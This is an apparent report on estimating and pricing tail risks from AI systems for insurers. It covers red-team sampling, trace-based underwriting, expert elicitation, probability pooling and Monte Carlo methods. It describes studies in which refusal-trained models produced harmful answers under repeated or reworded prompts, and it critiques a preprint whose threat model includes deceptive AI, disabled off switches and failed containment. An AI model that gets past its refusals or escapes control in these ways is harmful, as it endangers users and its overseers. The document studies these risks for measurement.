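A successful attack shows that a loss of a certain size is possible, which gives a minimum for the worst case. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the next attempt may succeed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated attempts by putting 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, but it complied at least once with 74 percent when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

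Small changes in wording also affect test results. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. Testers who had tried only the original wording of one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, would have called Microsoft's Phi-4 safe, because the chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. Rewording raised that chance to 19 percent.

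Suppose testers attack the insurer's agent 10,000 times and fail every time. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attacks is probably below 3 in 10,000, so an attacker who tries a million times could still succeed 300 times. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. Jones and colleagues similarly note that automated searches for harmful prompts can miss model failures by looking in the wrong place. The test result also can't bound severity, because it doesn't show how much a successful attack would cost.

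Testers can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer samples by using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to cause harm, sampled its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples could measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to insurers. It also requires an AI judge that recognises harm reliably, and it measures only the failures that the judge looks for.

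Limits built into the system can bound severity. If a payment system outside the agent's control rejects any transfer above $10,000 and stops after 50 transfers a day, the agent can't send more than $500,000 a day, whatever an attacker persuades it to do. Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for defences that guarantee security by design than for filters that a creative attacker can get past. An insurer could go further and use only defences that guarantee security by design to cap the tail, and treat red teaming as evidence about frequency.

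### Pricing an agent's recorded actions

Xu and colleagues' method, trace-economic underwriting, estimates risk from an agent's trace, the log of the actions it took during a task. It scores each action by how hard it is to undo, multiplied by a weighted sum of how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the agent caused it. Reading a file scores zero because it changes nothing. The trace's risk score, R, combines the average score of all actions with the average score of the worst fifth. A fixed formula converts R into a probability of failure, which is combined with the client's assets and policy terms to calculate an expected claim.

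In one example, an agent repairs a date-handling fault and then rewrites a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check things, and almost all the risk comes from the rewrite. R is 0.290, which gives a failure probability of 22.1 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Even the steps that only read files leave the failure probability at 4.7 percent, because Xu and colleagues chose a formula that gives that value when R is zero.

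Trace-based prices missed the correct price by an average of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every client the same price. But the correct prices came from the researchers' own simulation, which drew a failure probability for each task and multiplied it by an average loss. The simulation then generated the agent's actions as noisy copies of the same probability, so the trace-based method recovered a number already built into the traces.

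Real data gave weaker results. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Xu and colleagues also calculated prices for 1,000 real logs, but no claims data existed, so they used their own rules to set the losses. Experts reviewed 300 of the loss labels and left 295 unchanged, but they rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully convincing in only 54 percent of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

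Xu and colleagues based the scale of the losses on 31 public cases and state that their figures are not final insurance rates. They also limit the method to agents with narrow roles and fixed permissions, since an agent that can do anything has no comparable history. Within those limits, the method gives insurers a good reason to collect traces now, so that they can later replace the invented losses with real claims.

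### Checks on a substitute

Before using substitute data, an insurer can check whether the losses arise in the same way as losses from AI failures, have the same limits on their size, and affect victims who are connected in the same way. Data that match on one of these points can differ on the others.

| Substitute | Same mechanism | Same limits on size | Same connection between victims |
|---|---|---|---|
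| Conventional picking machines, for AI robots | Partly, since both can jam but only the robots misidentify goods | Yes, if a failure stays in one warehouse | No, if many robots run the same software |
| Employees who copy protected text, for chatbots that do | Yes, the legal claim is similar | No, a chatbot can repeat the copy to millions of users | No, many companies use the same model |
| Cyber catastrophes, for faults in a widely used AI model | Partly, since many cyber losses need an attacker | Similar, since both depend on how many firms use the product | Similar |
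| Test prompts, for real use | Yes, if the test resembles real use | No, a test failure costs nothing | No, testers try each prompt separately |

Whether failures happen together can matter more than anything else in the table. Suppose the invented insurer covers 100 warehouses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million failure. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, as with conventional machines that wear out at different times, the chance of ten or more failures in a year is about 1 in 13 million. If all the robots run the same software and fail together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. The insurer could correctly estimate each warehouse's failure rate from records of conventional machines and still miss this risk.

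The insurer should also compare a substitute with its own losses, even if it has only 30. With a ξ of 1.5, which is typical of the cyber losses that Chen and Wang cite, and a scale of $1 million, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion would be 1 in 22. But a ξ of 1.5 lies just outside the 95 percent interval from the insurer's own fit, which gives some reason to doubt that its losses are as heavy-tailed as cyber losses.

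## Eliciting expert estimates and combining them

An insurer that has neither enough loss data of its own nor a good substitute can ask experts. It has to ask questions they can answer, then combine their conflicting answers into one estimate. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a procedure for both steps in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine cybercrime and espionage scenarios.

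### The questions

The method treats the expected yearly harm from a scenario as a product of four factors:

harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. Experts estimate each chance assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each quantity to the ones its probabilities depend on. The main input is the AI's capability, measured by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark.

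The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, mostly from historical data. They then asked experts what each value would be if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, has ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert faced up to 50 questions. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Participation can take up to a month of part-time work, and people who think AI matters little to crime may have had less reason to volunteer.

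Each question asked for four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the first two

This format comes from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which aims to reduce overconfidence. After the first round, experienced forecasters led an online discussion of the experts' reasons, and the experts then gave a second and final set of estimates. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous summaries of the others' views. IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree.

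### Drawing from one expert at a time

Software then fits a distribution to each answer. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the damage from one success, it uses the PERT distribution, which is defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one of the nine experts at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the factors together. Over many runs, this produces an equal-weight mixture, in which each expert supplies about a ninth of the simulated outcomes. The simulation includes the experts' uncertainty about the factors but not chance variation between years.

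Drawing all the factors from the same expert matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor tends to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose the hypothetical insurer asks two experts about one kind of AI failure.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100 | 10% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expert B | 10 | 1% | $1 million | $0.1 million |

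Taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert gives an average of $50 million. If the program chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 55 × 5.5 percent × $5.5 million, or $17 million. Many of those draws would pair A's number of attempts with B's damage, a combination that neither expert believes.

The mixture is also sensitive to high answers. If B said zero, the average would still be $50 million, but if A raised the damage to $20 million, the average would double. An insurer should therefore check the answers for mistakes before running the simulation. Murray and colleagues found suspicious answers from two of their nine experts. One gave a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently having ignored the starting figure. The other gave the same estimate at all five difficulty levels.

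### Confidence and disagreement

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of it. To see whether the nine experts allowed for this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. A positive correlation means that the expert tended to give wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

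Some of the experts may therefore have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. But the score measures only how an expert's confidence relates to the group, and the whole group could be wrong. An expert with better information than the others should be both confident and far from the group average. Equal weighting gives all nine experts the same influence, whether they are overconfident or better informed.

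The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit. For an insurer, the inputs that determine the size of losses are therefore the least certain.

### Language models as experts

Human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity professionals. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the humans'.

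The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps compound when the model multiplies its factors. If all three quantities were 70 percent lower, the human total would be about 37 times the simulated one. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was, in at least one case, more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

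The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did and gave less weight to extreme outcomes. In two scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts expecting AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and often giving narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI.

A narrower range can lower the mean. Suppose an expert estimates that the damage without AI is most likely $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $30 million. The PERT mean is $6.5 million. With AI, the expert raises the most likely value to $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $5 million. The mean falls to $3.2 million, although the expert thinks a typical attack has become worse.

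In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid the scores of individual AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate them from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20 points. Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber report.

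This is less reassuring for rare losses. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than any the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. The experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals.

Ranges that are too narrow matter most in the tail. Suppose an expert's errors are normally distributed and their "90 percent" ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. The real spread is then about twice the stated one, and an outcome the expert puts at 1 in 740 has a real chance of about 1 in 16.

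Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own simulated panels. The human and simulated answers to one question differed systematically, and they traced the gap to ambiguous wording by reading the reasons given. When they reran the question with clearer instructions, the estimates became consistent. An insurer could use a simulated panel to find unclear questions before paying human experts to answer them.

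### Why the method misses the tail

The ransomware model estimates the damage per successful attack, which probably has a heavy tail. Murray and colleagues asked experts about the mean damage, so an expert's range describes uncertainty about that mean and not how much individual losses vary. The PERT distribution caps the mean, so the simulation can't produce a larger one.

Suppose an expert tells the invented insurer that the average loss above $1 million is probably $3 million, but could be anywhere from $2 million to $10 million. A PERT distribution with these values has a mean of $4 million and a maximum of $10 million. With six losses a year, the simulated yearly total can never exceed $60 million, and the chance of a loss above $1 billion is zero. But if the losses follow a power law, the same answers imply very different chances of such a loss.

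| Average loss above $1 million | Alpha | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 | 1 in 170,000 |
| $4 million | 1.33 | 1 in 1,700 |
| $10 million | 1.11 | 1 in 360 |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

It would help if the insurer asked about individual losses, such as what size of loss one in ten exceeds and what size one in 100 exceeds, and then fitted a power law to the two answers. If an expert says $5 million and $30 million, alpha is about 1.29 and the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is about 1 in 1,500. If the second answer is $50 million instead, alpha is 1 and the chance is about 1 in 330. The estimate is still fragile, but the method no longer forces it to be zero, and the expert can see what each answer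 implies and revise it.

### Combining three probabilities

The insurer could instead ask each expert directly for the chance of a loss above $1 billion next year. Suppose three experts answer 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 20 percent. The combined figure depends on the rule used to combine their answers.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected cost of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 7.0% | $70 million |
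| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.3% | $13 million |
| Bayes' rule, independent experts, 1% prior | 2.4% | $24 million |
| Bayes' rule, independent experts, 10% prior | 0.02% | $0.2 million |

The average is also called linear pooling. SaferAI's mixture is a version of it that averages whole distributions instead of single probabilities.

The geometric mean of the odds is also called logarithmic pooling. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 395,604, and the cube root is about 1 to 73, or a probability of 1.3 percent.

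Bayes' rule treats each answer as evidence. It assumes that every expert began with the insurer's prior and then changed it after seeing private information. The strength of that information is the expert's odds divided by the prior odds:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × (odds₂ / prior odds) × (odds₃ / prior odds)

| Expert's answer | Evidence if the prior is 1% | Evidence if the prior is 10% |
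|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 24.75 | 2.25 |
| All three multiplied | 2.45 | 0.0018 |

A Bayes factor above 1 is evidence for a catastrophe, and one below 1 is evidence against it. If the prior is 1 percent, the expert who answers 1 percent has learned nothing new. If the prior is 10 percent, the same answer is strong evidence against a catastrophe. Raising the prior from 1 to 10 percent therefore turns two of the three answers into strong evidence against a catastrophe and lowers the combined probability from 2.4 percent to 0.02 percent.

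The 0.02 percent figure makes sense only if the experts started at 10 percent, and experts rarely say where they started. The insurer could ask each of them for a starting probability before the discussion, or take one from the history of similar technologies. It shouldn't choose a high prior to be cautious, because in this formula a higher prior lowers the combined estimate.

### Shared information

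In practice, the experts' evidence probably overlaps. If the evidence follows a normal distribution and the correlation between any two experts is ρ, then n experts provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. The next table applies this to the insurer's three experts.

| Correlation between experts | Number of independent experts they count as | Combined, 1% prior | Combined, 10% prior |
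|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6% | 0.47% |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The prior matters less as the correlation rises. When the three experts count as one, the result is the geometric mean of the odds, whatever the prior. Logarithmic pooling is therefore a sensible choice for an insurer that doesn't know its experts' priors and thinks they share nearly all their information.

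### The case for each rule

Averaging the probabilities is the right rule if one expert is correct and the insurer has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule with an example of two experts who say 10 percent and 1 percent. The average is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2 percent. In the insurer's case, if there is a one in three chance that the expert who said 20 percent is correct, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 6.7 percent, however low the other two estimates are.

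The drawback of averaging is that the highest answer largely determines the result. If the lowest expert said one in a million instead of 0.1 percent, the average would still be 7.0 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds would drop from 1.3 percent to 0.14 percent. Logarithmic pooling, which uses the geometric mean, is therefore vulnerable to an overconfident optimist, and a single answer of zero would force the combined probability to zero.

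Logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, gives the same result whether the estimates are combined before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all three experts learn of a near miss that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. If each expert updates and the insurer then averages their probabilities, it gets 27 percent. If it instead updates the old average of 7.0 percent, it gets 43 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 12 percent in either order. Comparisons on large sets of forecasting questions have also tended to favour it, but those questions had known outcomes, and nobody can run the same test on billion-dollar AI losses.

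But logarithmic pooling can change the total probability of a catastrophe when the insurer splits it into types. Suppose one expert gives a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe from a cyberattack and a 1 percent chance of one from any other cause, and another expert reverses the two figures. Both put the total at 10 percent. Pooling the totals gives 10 percent, but pooling the three outcomes separately (cyberattack, other cause, no catastrophe) and rescaling them to sum to 100 percent gives a total of 6.25 percent. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 10 percent either way.

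The insurer can also use its own loss record to weigh the experts. If losses above $1 million follow a power law and arrive six times a year, each expert's answer implies a value of alpha.

| Expert's answer | Implied alpha | Weight after the 30 recorded losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.26 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.93 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.48 | about 1 in 800,000 |

The weights start equal, then change according to how likely each alpha makes the insurer's original record. The best-fitting alpha for that record was 1.5. An alpha of 0.48 would put about ten of the 30 losses above $10 million, more than the record can contain. With the new weights, the three answers average 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 610, instead of 7.0 percent.

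This calculation is reliable only if a single power law describes all the losses. The expert who said 20 percent may expect a common-cause event unlike anything in the record, and 30 ordinary losses would then provide little evidence about whether the expert is right. The insurer should ask what kind of event the expert has in mind before discarding the estimate.

### One large question or many small ones

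SaferAI's method breaks the risk into small parts, but critics doubt that this makes estimates of the total more accurate. In an online discussion with Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote the cyber report, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger guessed that experts would estimate total damage more accurately if someone simply described the AI and asked them for the total.

Roger mainly argues that the model leaves out effects that could change the total several times over. For example, more criminals will make more attempts if an attack becomes profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses rise. If AI doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, 100 attempts a year will produce ten successes instead of five. But if the higher profits also triple the number of attempts, there will be 30. An expert who answers a direct question can allow for this, but the model can't, because it doesn't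 link the number of attempts to the chance of success.

Roger also objects to Kryś's argument that small questions are useful because experts agree on them more easily. Roger argues that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the parts. The simulation would then hide the largest source of uncertainty. Roger does favour asking experts to explain their totals, with explicit models if they like.

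Kryś replies that experts told the team narrow questions were easier to reason about. When the question is broad, two experts may give different answers only because they imagine different scenarios. Kryś also refers to a textbook on elicitation that cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question led to better estimates, but accepts that the findings may not apply to AI. With the model, readers can also see which step contributes most to the risk, which they can't see from a single total.

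Kryś concedes that the team doesn't know whether the gain from asking easier questions is lost when the answers are multiplied together. Modelling links between the factors would require experts to estimate even more numbers, and poor estimates might make the model worse. The team would like to ask both the easier questions and the direct ones, and use the direct answers to check the model, but hasn't had the time or money.

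Whether splitting an estimate into smaller questions helps depends on how the errors combine. If ten factors are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product will typically be off by a factor of about nine. A direct estimate that is usually within a factor of five would be better. Errors in the same direction are worse because they don't cancel. If an expert sets each of ten factors 10 percent too low, the product will be 65 percent too low.

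People who multiply long chains of probabilities often get a result that is too low, because they don't fully allow for the earlier steps having succeeded. This is called the multiple-stages fallacy. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* suggests that it may explain much of the gap between the draft's estimate of about 5 percent and their own higher one.

Leaving out possible routes to a loss has the same effect as underestimating a step. Murray and colleagues say that a detailed model will inevitably miss some routes that an expert judging the whole would have allowed for. The standard correction is a "leak" term for causes the model doesn't list, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

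### Panels that answered directly

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to SaferAI, asking many experts broad questions. In late 2025 they asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study. For each risk, the experts spread their probability across five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions.

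Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4. Saeri and colleagues state that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval reflects uncertainty about the experts' average belief, so it would narrow with more experts even if all of them were wrong.

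An insurer could not add up the experts' answers because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone build a weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5 percent if they all led to the same catastrophe. The study did not collect estimates of the overlap.

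The money scale would also be hard to use. One level covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and the next starts above $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. Because deaths, money and damage to institutions share a scale, a 20 percent answer from an expert thinking about democracy can't be used to estimate insured losses.

Researchers can ask experts directly about a specific outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent on the assumption that language models had gained several specified abilities.

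Like SaferAI's design, this one connects risk to what AI can do, but the experts make the connection themselves. The researchers reported the median, which ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. For the insurer's three experts, the median would be 1 percent, and would stay at 1 percent if the highest answer rose from 20 to 90 percent.

The insurer could similarly ask its experts to estimate the chance of a loss above $1 billion next year, first with today's AI agents and then with agents that can work alone for a week. It could compare their answers with the total from a model like SaferAI's. If the experts estimate 1 percent and the model gives 0.05 percent, the insurer can show them the model and ask which factor is wrong or what is missing.

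## Running the simulation, including failures that hit many users at once

The basic simulation treats its inputs as exact, but the invented insurer is uncertain about all of them. Its shape parameter ξ could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.44, its frequency estimate depends on a prior, and its experts disagree. Modellers handle this uncertainty with nested simulation, which runs one simulation inside another.

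### Two loops

The outer loop draws possible inputs, and the inner loop draws possible years:

1. Draw one set of inputs, such as a shape, a scale and a yearly rate, from the posterior.
2. Keep that set fixed and simulate many years with it.
3. Record the results for that set, such as the share of years with a loss above $1 billion.
4. Draw a new set and repeat, a thousand times or more.

The insurer averages the results over all the sets to get its probability of a billion-dollar loss. The spread between sets shows how much that probability depends on inputs the insurer doesn't know.

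Suppose the posterior gives ξ a 25 percent chance of being 0.5, a 50 percent chance of being 0.8 and a 25 percent chance of being 1.1. As before, the insurer has six losses a year, with a scale of $1 million.

| What the simulation includes | Result for the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Chance only, with ξ fixed at 0.8 | 1 in 710 |
| Both, in one loop that draws a new ξ for every year | 1 in 300 |
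| Both, in two loops | 1 in 300 on average, from values of 1 in 42,000, 1 in 710 and 1 in 97 |
| Uncertain inputs only | None, only an average yearly loss of $18 million, $36 million or infinity |

Without the outer loop, the insurer's estimate is less than half the right figure, because nearly four fifths of the risk comes from the possibility that ξ is 1.1. Perrier's warehouse simulation lacks this loop and draws outcomes from fixed distributions. SaferAI's simulation lacks the inner loop, so it produces only averages, not individual bad years.

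A single merged loop gives the right probability for one year, but the insurer can't tell from it whether 1 in 300 is a well-established rate or an average of values that differ more than 400-fold. Better data would change the answer much only in the second case.

A simulation can greatly understate the chance of many failures in one year if it redraws an uncertain input for each client. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clients who all have the same yearly chance of a failure, which is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. If the program draws the rate once per simulated year and uses it for every client, the chance of 30 or more failures is about 26 percent. If it draws a new rate for each client, the high and low rates average out and the chance falls to about 2 percent. An input that is wrong for one client is probably wrong for all of them, so each simulated year has to use the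 same value across the whole portfolio.

Running both loops takes a lot of computing. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) explains the trade-off, in which too few outer draws make the result noisy and too few inner draws bias it. The bias arises because noise from the inner loop looks like uncertainty about the inputs. With 10,000 inner years and ξ known to be 0.8, the simulation would produce about 14 losses of at least a billion dollars, but anything from 10 to 18 would be ordinary. The estimated annual chance of such a loss would vary from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 560 between identical sets of inputs.

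For a fixed total number of simulated years, the best number of outer draws grows as that total to the power 2/3, and the best number of inner draws as the total to the power 1/3. With a million simulated years, that would mean roughly 10,000 outer sets of 100 years each. A hundred years is far too few to estimate the chance of a 1-in-710 event, but the insurer can calculate that chance for each set by formula and use the inner loop only for yearly totals. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) reduces the computation by using the same inner draws for several outer sets.

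### How slowly the average settles

Any simulation with a finite number of draws has some error, which is easy to estimate for a probability. With ξ at 0.8, a run of 100,000 years contains about 141 losses above $1 billion, give or take 12, so the estimated probability is typically within about 8 percent of the true one. Simulating four times as many years halves the error, however heavy the tail is.

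The average loss settles down much more slowly. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures this rate as the number of draws N grows. For a light tail, the typical error shrinks as N to the power −0.5. For a power law with alpha between 1 and 2, it eventually shrinks as N to the power −(1 − ξ), where ξ = 1/alpha. At a ξ of 0.8 the power is −0.2, so one more correct digit takes 100,000 times as many draws, compared with 100 times as many for a light tail.

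Averaging is slightly less effective in small samples. Taleb's figures for a power law with an alpha of 1.25 (a ξ of 0.8) imply that averaging 30 losses reduces the typical error by only 45 percent, compared with 82 percent for normally distributed data.

The average settles slowly because much of the true mean comes from losses that rarely appear in a run. For each run length, the next table shows the loss size that a run exceeds once on average, and how much of the true mean comes from larger losses.

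| Simulated years | Size exceeded once on average | Share of the mean from larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.3 billion | 18% |
| 100,000 | $52 billion | 7% |
| 10 million | $2.1 trillion | 3% |
| 10 billion | $520 trillion | 0.7% |

A typical run contains too few of these giant losses, so its average is too low. Occasionally a run contains one far larger than expected, and its average is far too high. With an alpha of 1.25, about 80 percent of long runs have averages below the true mean. If four of five runs give similar averages and the fifth is much higher, an analyst may be tempted to discard the fifth as a glitch, which would make the estimate worse.

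The $520 trillion in the last row is several times the yearly output of the world economy, so the extra digits would mean little without a maximum loss.

### Drawing the tail on purpose

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to measure rare harmful answers, can also reduce error in the loss simulation. The program draws large losses more often than the loss model predicts, then weights the results to correct for this.

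With a ξ of 0.8, about one loss in 4,300 exceeds $1 billion. If the insurer instead draws from a much heavier tail, where about one in four does, each draw above $1 billion counts as only about 0.0009 of a loss on average. Estimating the chance of such a loss to within about 10 percent then takes some 1,200 draws, compared with about 430,000 without weights. The error in the estimated mean again shrinks as N to the power −0.5 if the insurer draws from a tail with a ξ above 2.

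Importance sampling helps most at the far end of the tail. Hult and Svensson (2009), in *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling*, estimated the Expected Shortfall of a sum of heavy-tailed losses in the worst 1 in 100,000 cases. The true value was 154.7. Plain simulation gave 132.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 491.7 between estimates. Importance sampling gave 154.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

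Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the insurer drew from a tail with a ξ of 0.5 and weighted the results to represent a ξ of 0.8, only one draw in 250,000 would exceed $1 billion. A run of 1,200 draws would almost certainly contain none, so the estimated probability of such a loss and its estimated error would both be zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that an error estimated from the draws themselves is unreliable for this reason.

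They also show that the method needs roughly e^L draws, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the real distribution differs from the one the program draws from. With far fewer draws, the estimate is likely to be too low. L adds up over independent inputs, so the number of draws needed grows very quickly as the program alters more of them. If each altered input adds 0.5 to L, the program needs about 150 draws for ten inputs and about 72 billion for 50.

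A second shortcut uses the fact that, with heavy tails, one huge loss usually causes an extreme total. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes the Asmussen–Kroese method, which simulates all but one of the year's losses, then uses a formula to calculate the chance that the remaining loss is the largest and pushes the total over the threshold. The method requires independent losses. If the insurer's worst year would come from thousands of medium-sized losses with one cause, neither this shortcut nor a heavier tail for single losses will capture it.

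### A narrow interval around uncertain inputs

These methods reduce simulation error but not errors in the inputs. A June 2026 preprint illustrates the difference. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, and reports a median of 12.8 percent with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4.

The model has six threats, such as deceptive AI or a disabled off switch, each with two or three barriers that could stop it. For each threat, the program multiplies the probability of the threat by the chance that every barrier fails. It then adds the six results. Each of the 23 inputs has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The program draws each input 1,000 times from a triangular distribution over its range.

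The input ranges allow a much wider spread of results than the reported interval. The formula gives 4.3 percent with every input at its lowest value and 30.1 percent with every input at its highest. That interval is narrow because the program draws the 23 inputs independently, so high values of some offset low values of others. If the inputs all moved up and down together, the same ranges would give a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent.

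These inputs are probably correlated to some extent. Someone who overrates one safeguard is likely to overrate others. AI alignment techniques also appear as a barrier against three of the six threats, and the program draws their failure rate separately for each threat. The same techniques can therefore work well against one threat and badly against another in the same iteration.

The inputs have little support. The estimate that containment fails 50 to 70 percent of the time rests largely on an inference from a wiki page about role-playing experiments in which a person played the AI. Many other entries carry a note that the cited source contains no direct figure. The model also treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, yet the upper ends of their ranges add up to 128 percent.

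Several of the preprint's inputs come from expert estimates, so some agreement with those estimates was inevitable, though the preprint presents it as support. The preprint also presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but the interval measures only how much a sum of independent guesses varies when each guess stays within its chosen range. The interval leaves out the possibility that the formula is wrong and the disagreement between experts, which the preprint puts at 10 to 80 percent in one survey. Using a million draws instead of 1,000 would again produce an interval about three points wide, with more accurate endpoints.

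### Correlated failures and the Gaussian copula

Dependence matters even more when the simulation covers many clients, because it decides whether their losses come in the same year. The usual tool is a copula, as in Perrier's warehouse simulation. The most popular version, the Gaussian copula, works as follows for two clients:

1. Draw two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation.
2. Convert each number to its rank, from 0 for the lowest possible value to 1 for the highest.
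3. Read off the loss that has the same rank in each client's own loss distribution.

The drawback appears with extreme losses. The table shows how likely the second client is to have a large loss in a year when the first does, if each client has the same overall chance of one. The Gaussian copula has a correlation of 0.5. In the alternative, 30 percent of each client's large losses come from a shared fault that hits both.

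| Chance of a large loss for each client | Second client also hit, Gaussian copula | Second client also hit, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 30% |

The Gaussian copula and the shared-fault model nearly agree for common losses. But if a shared fault is the real cause, the Gaussian copula makes a joint 1-in-10,000 loss about 13 times too rare. This copula has a property called asymptotic independence, which means that with any correlation below 1, extreme losses become effectively unrelated as they get rarer. Giving individual clients heavier-tailed losses doesn't remove this property, as *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) points out.

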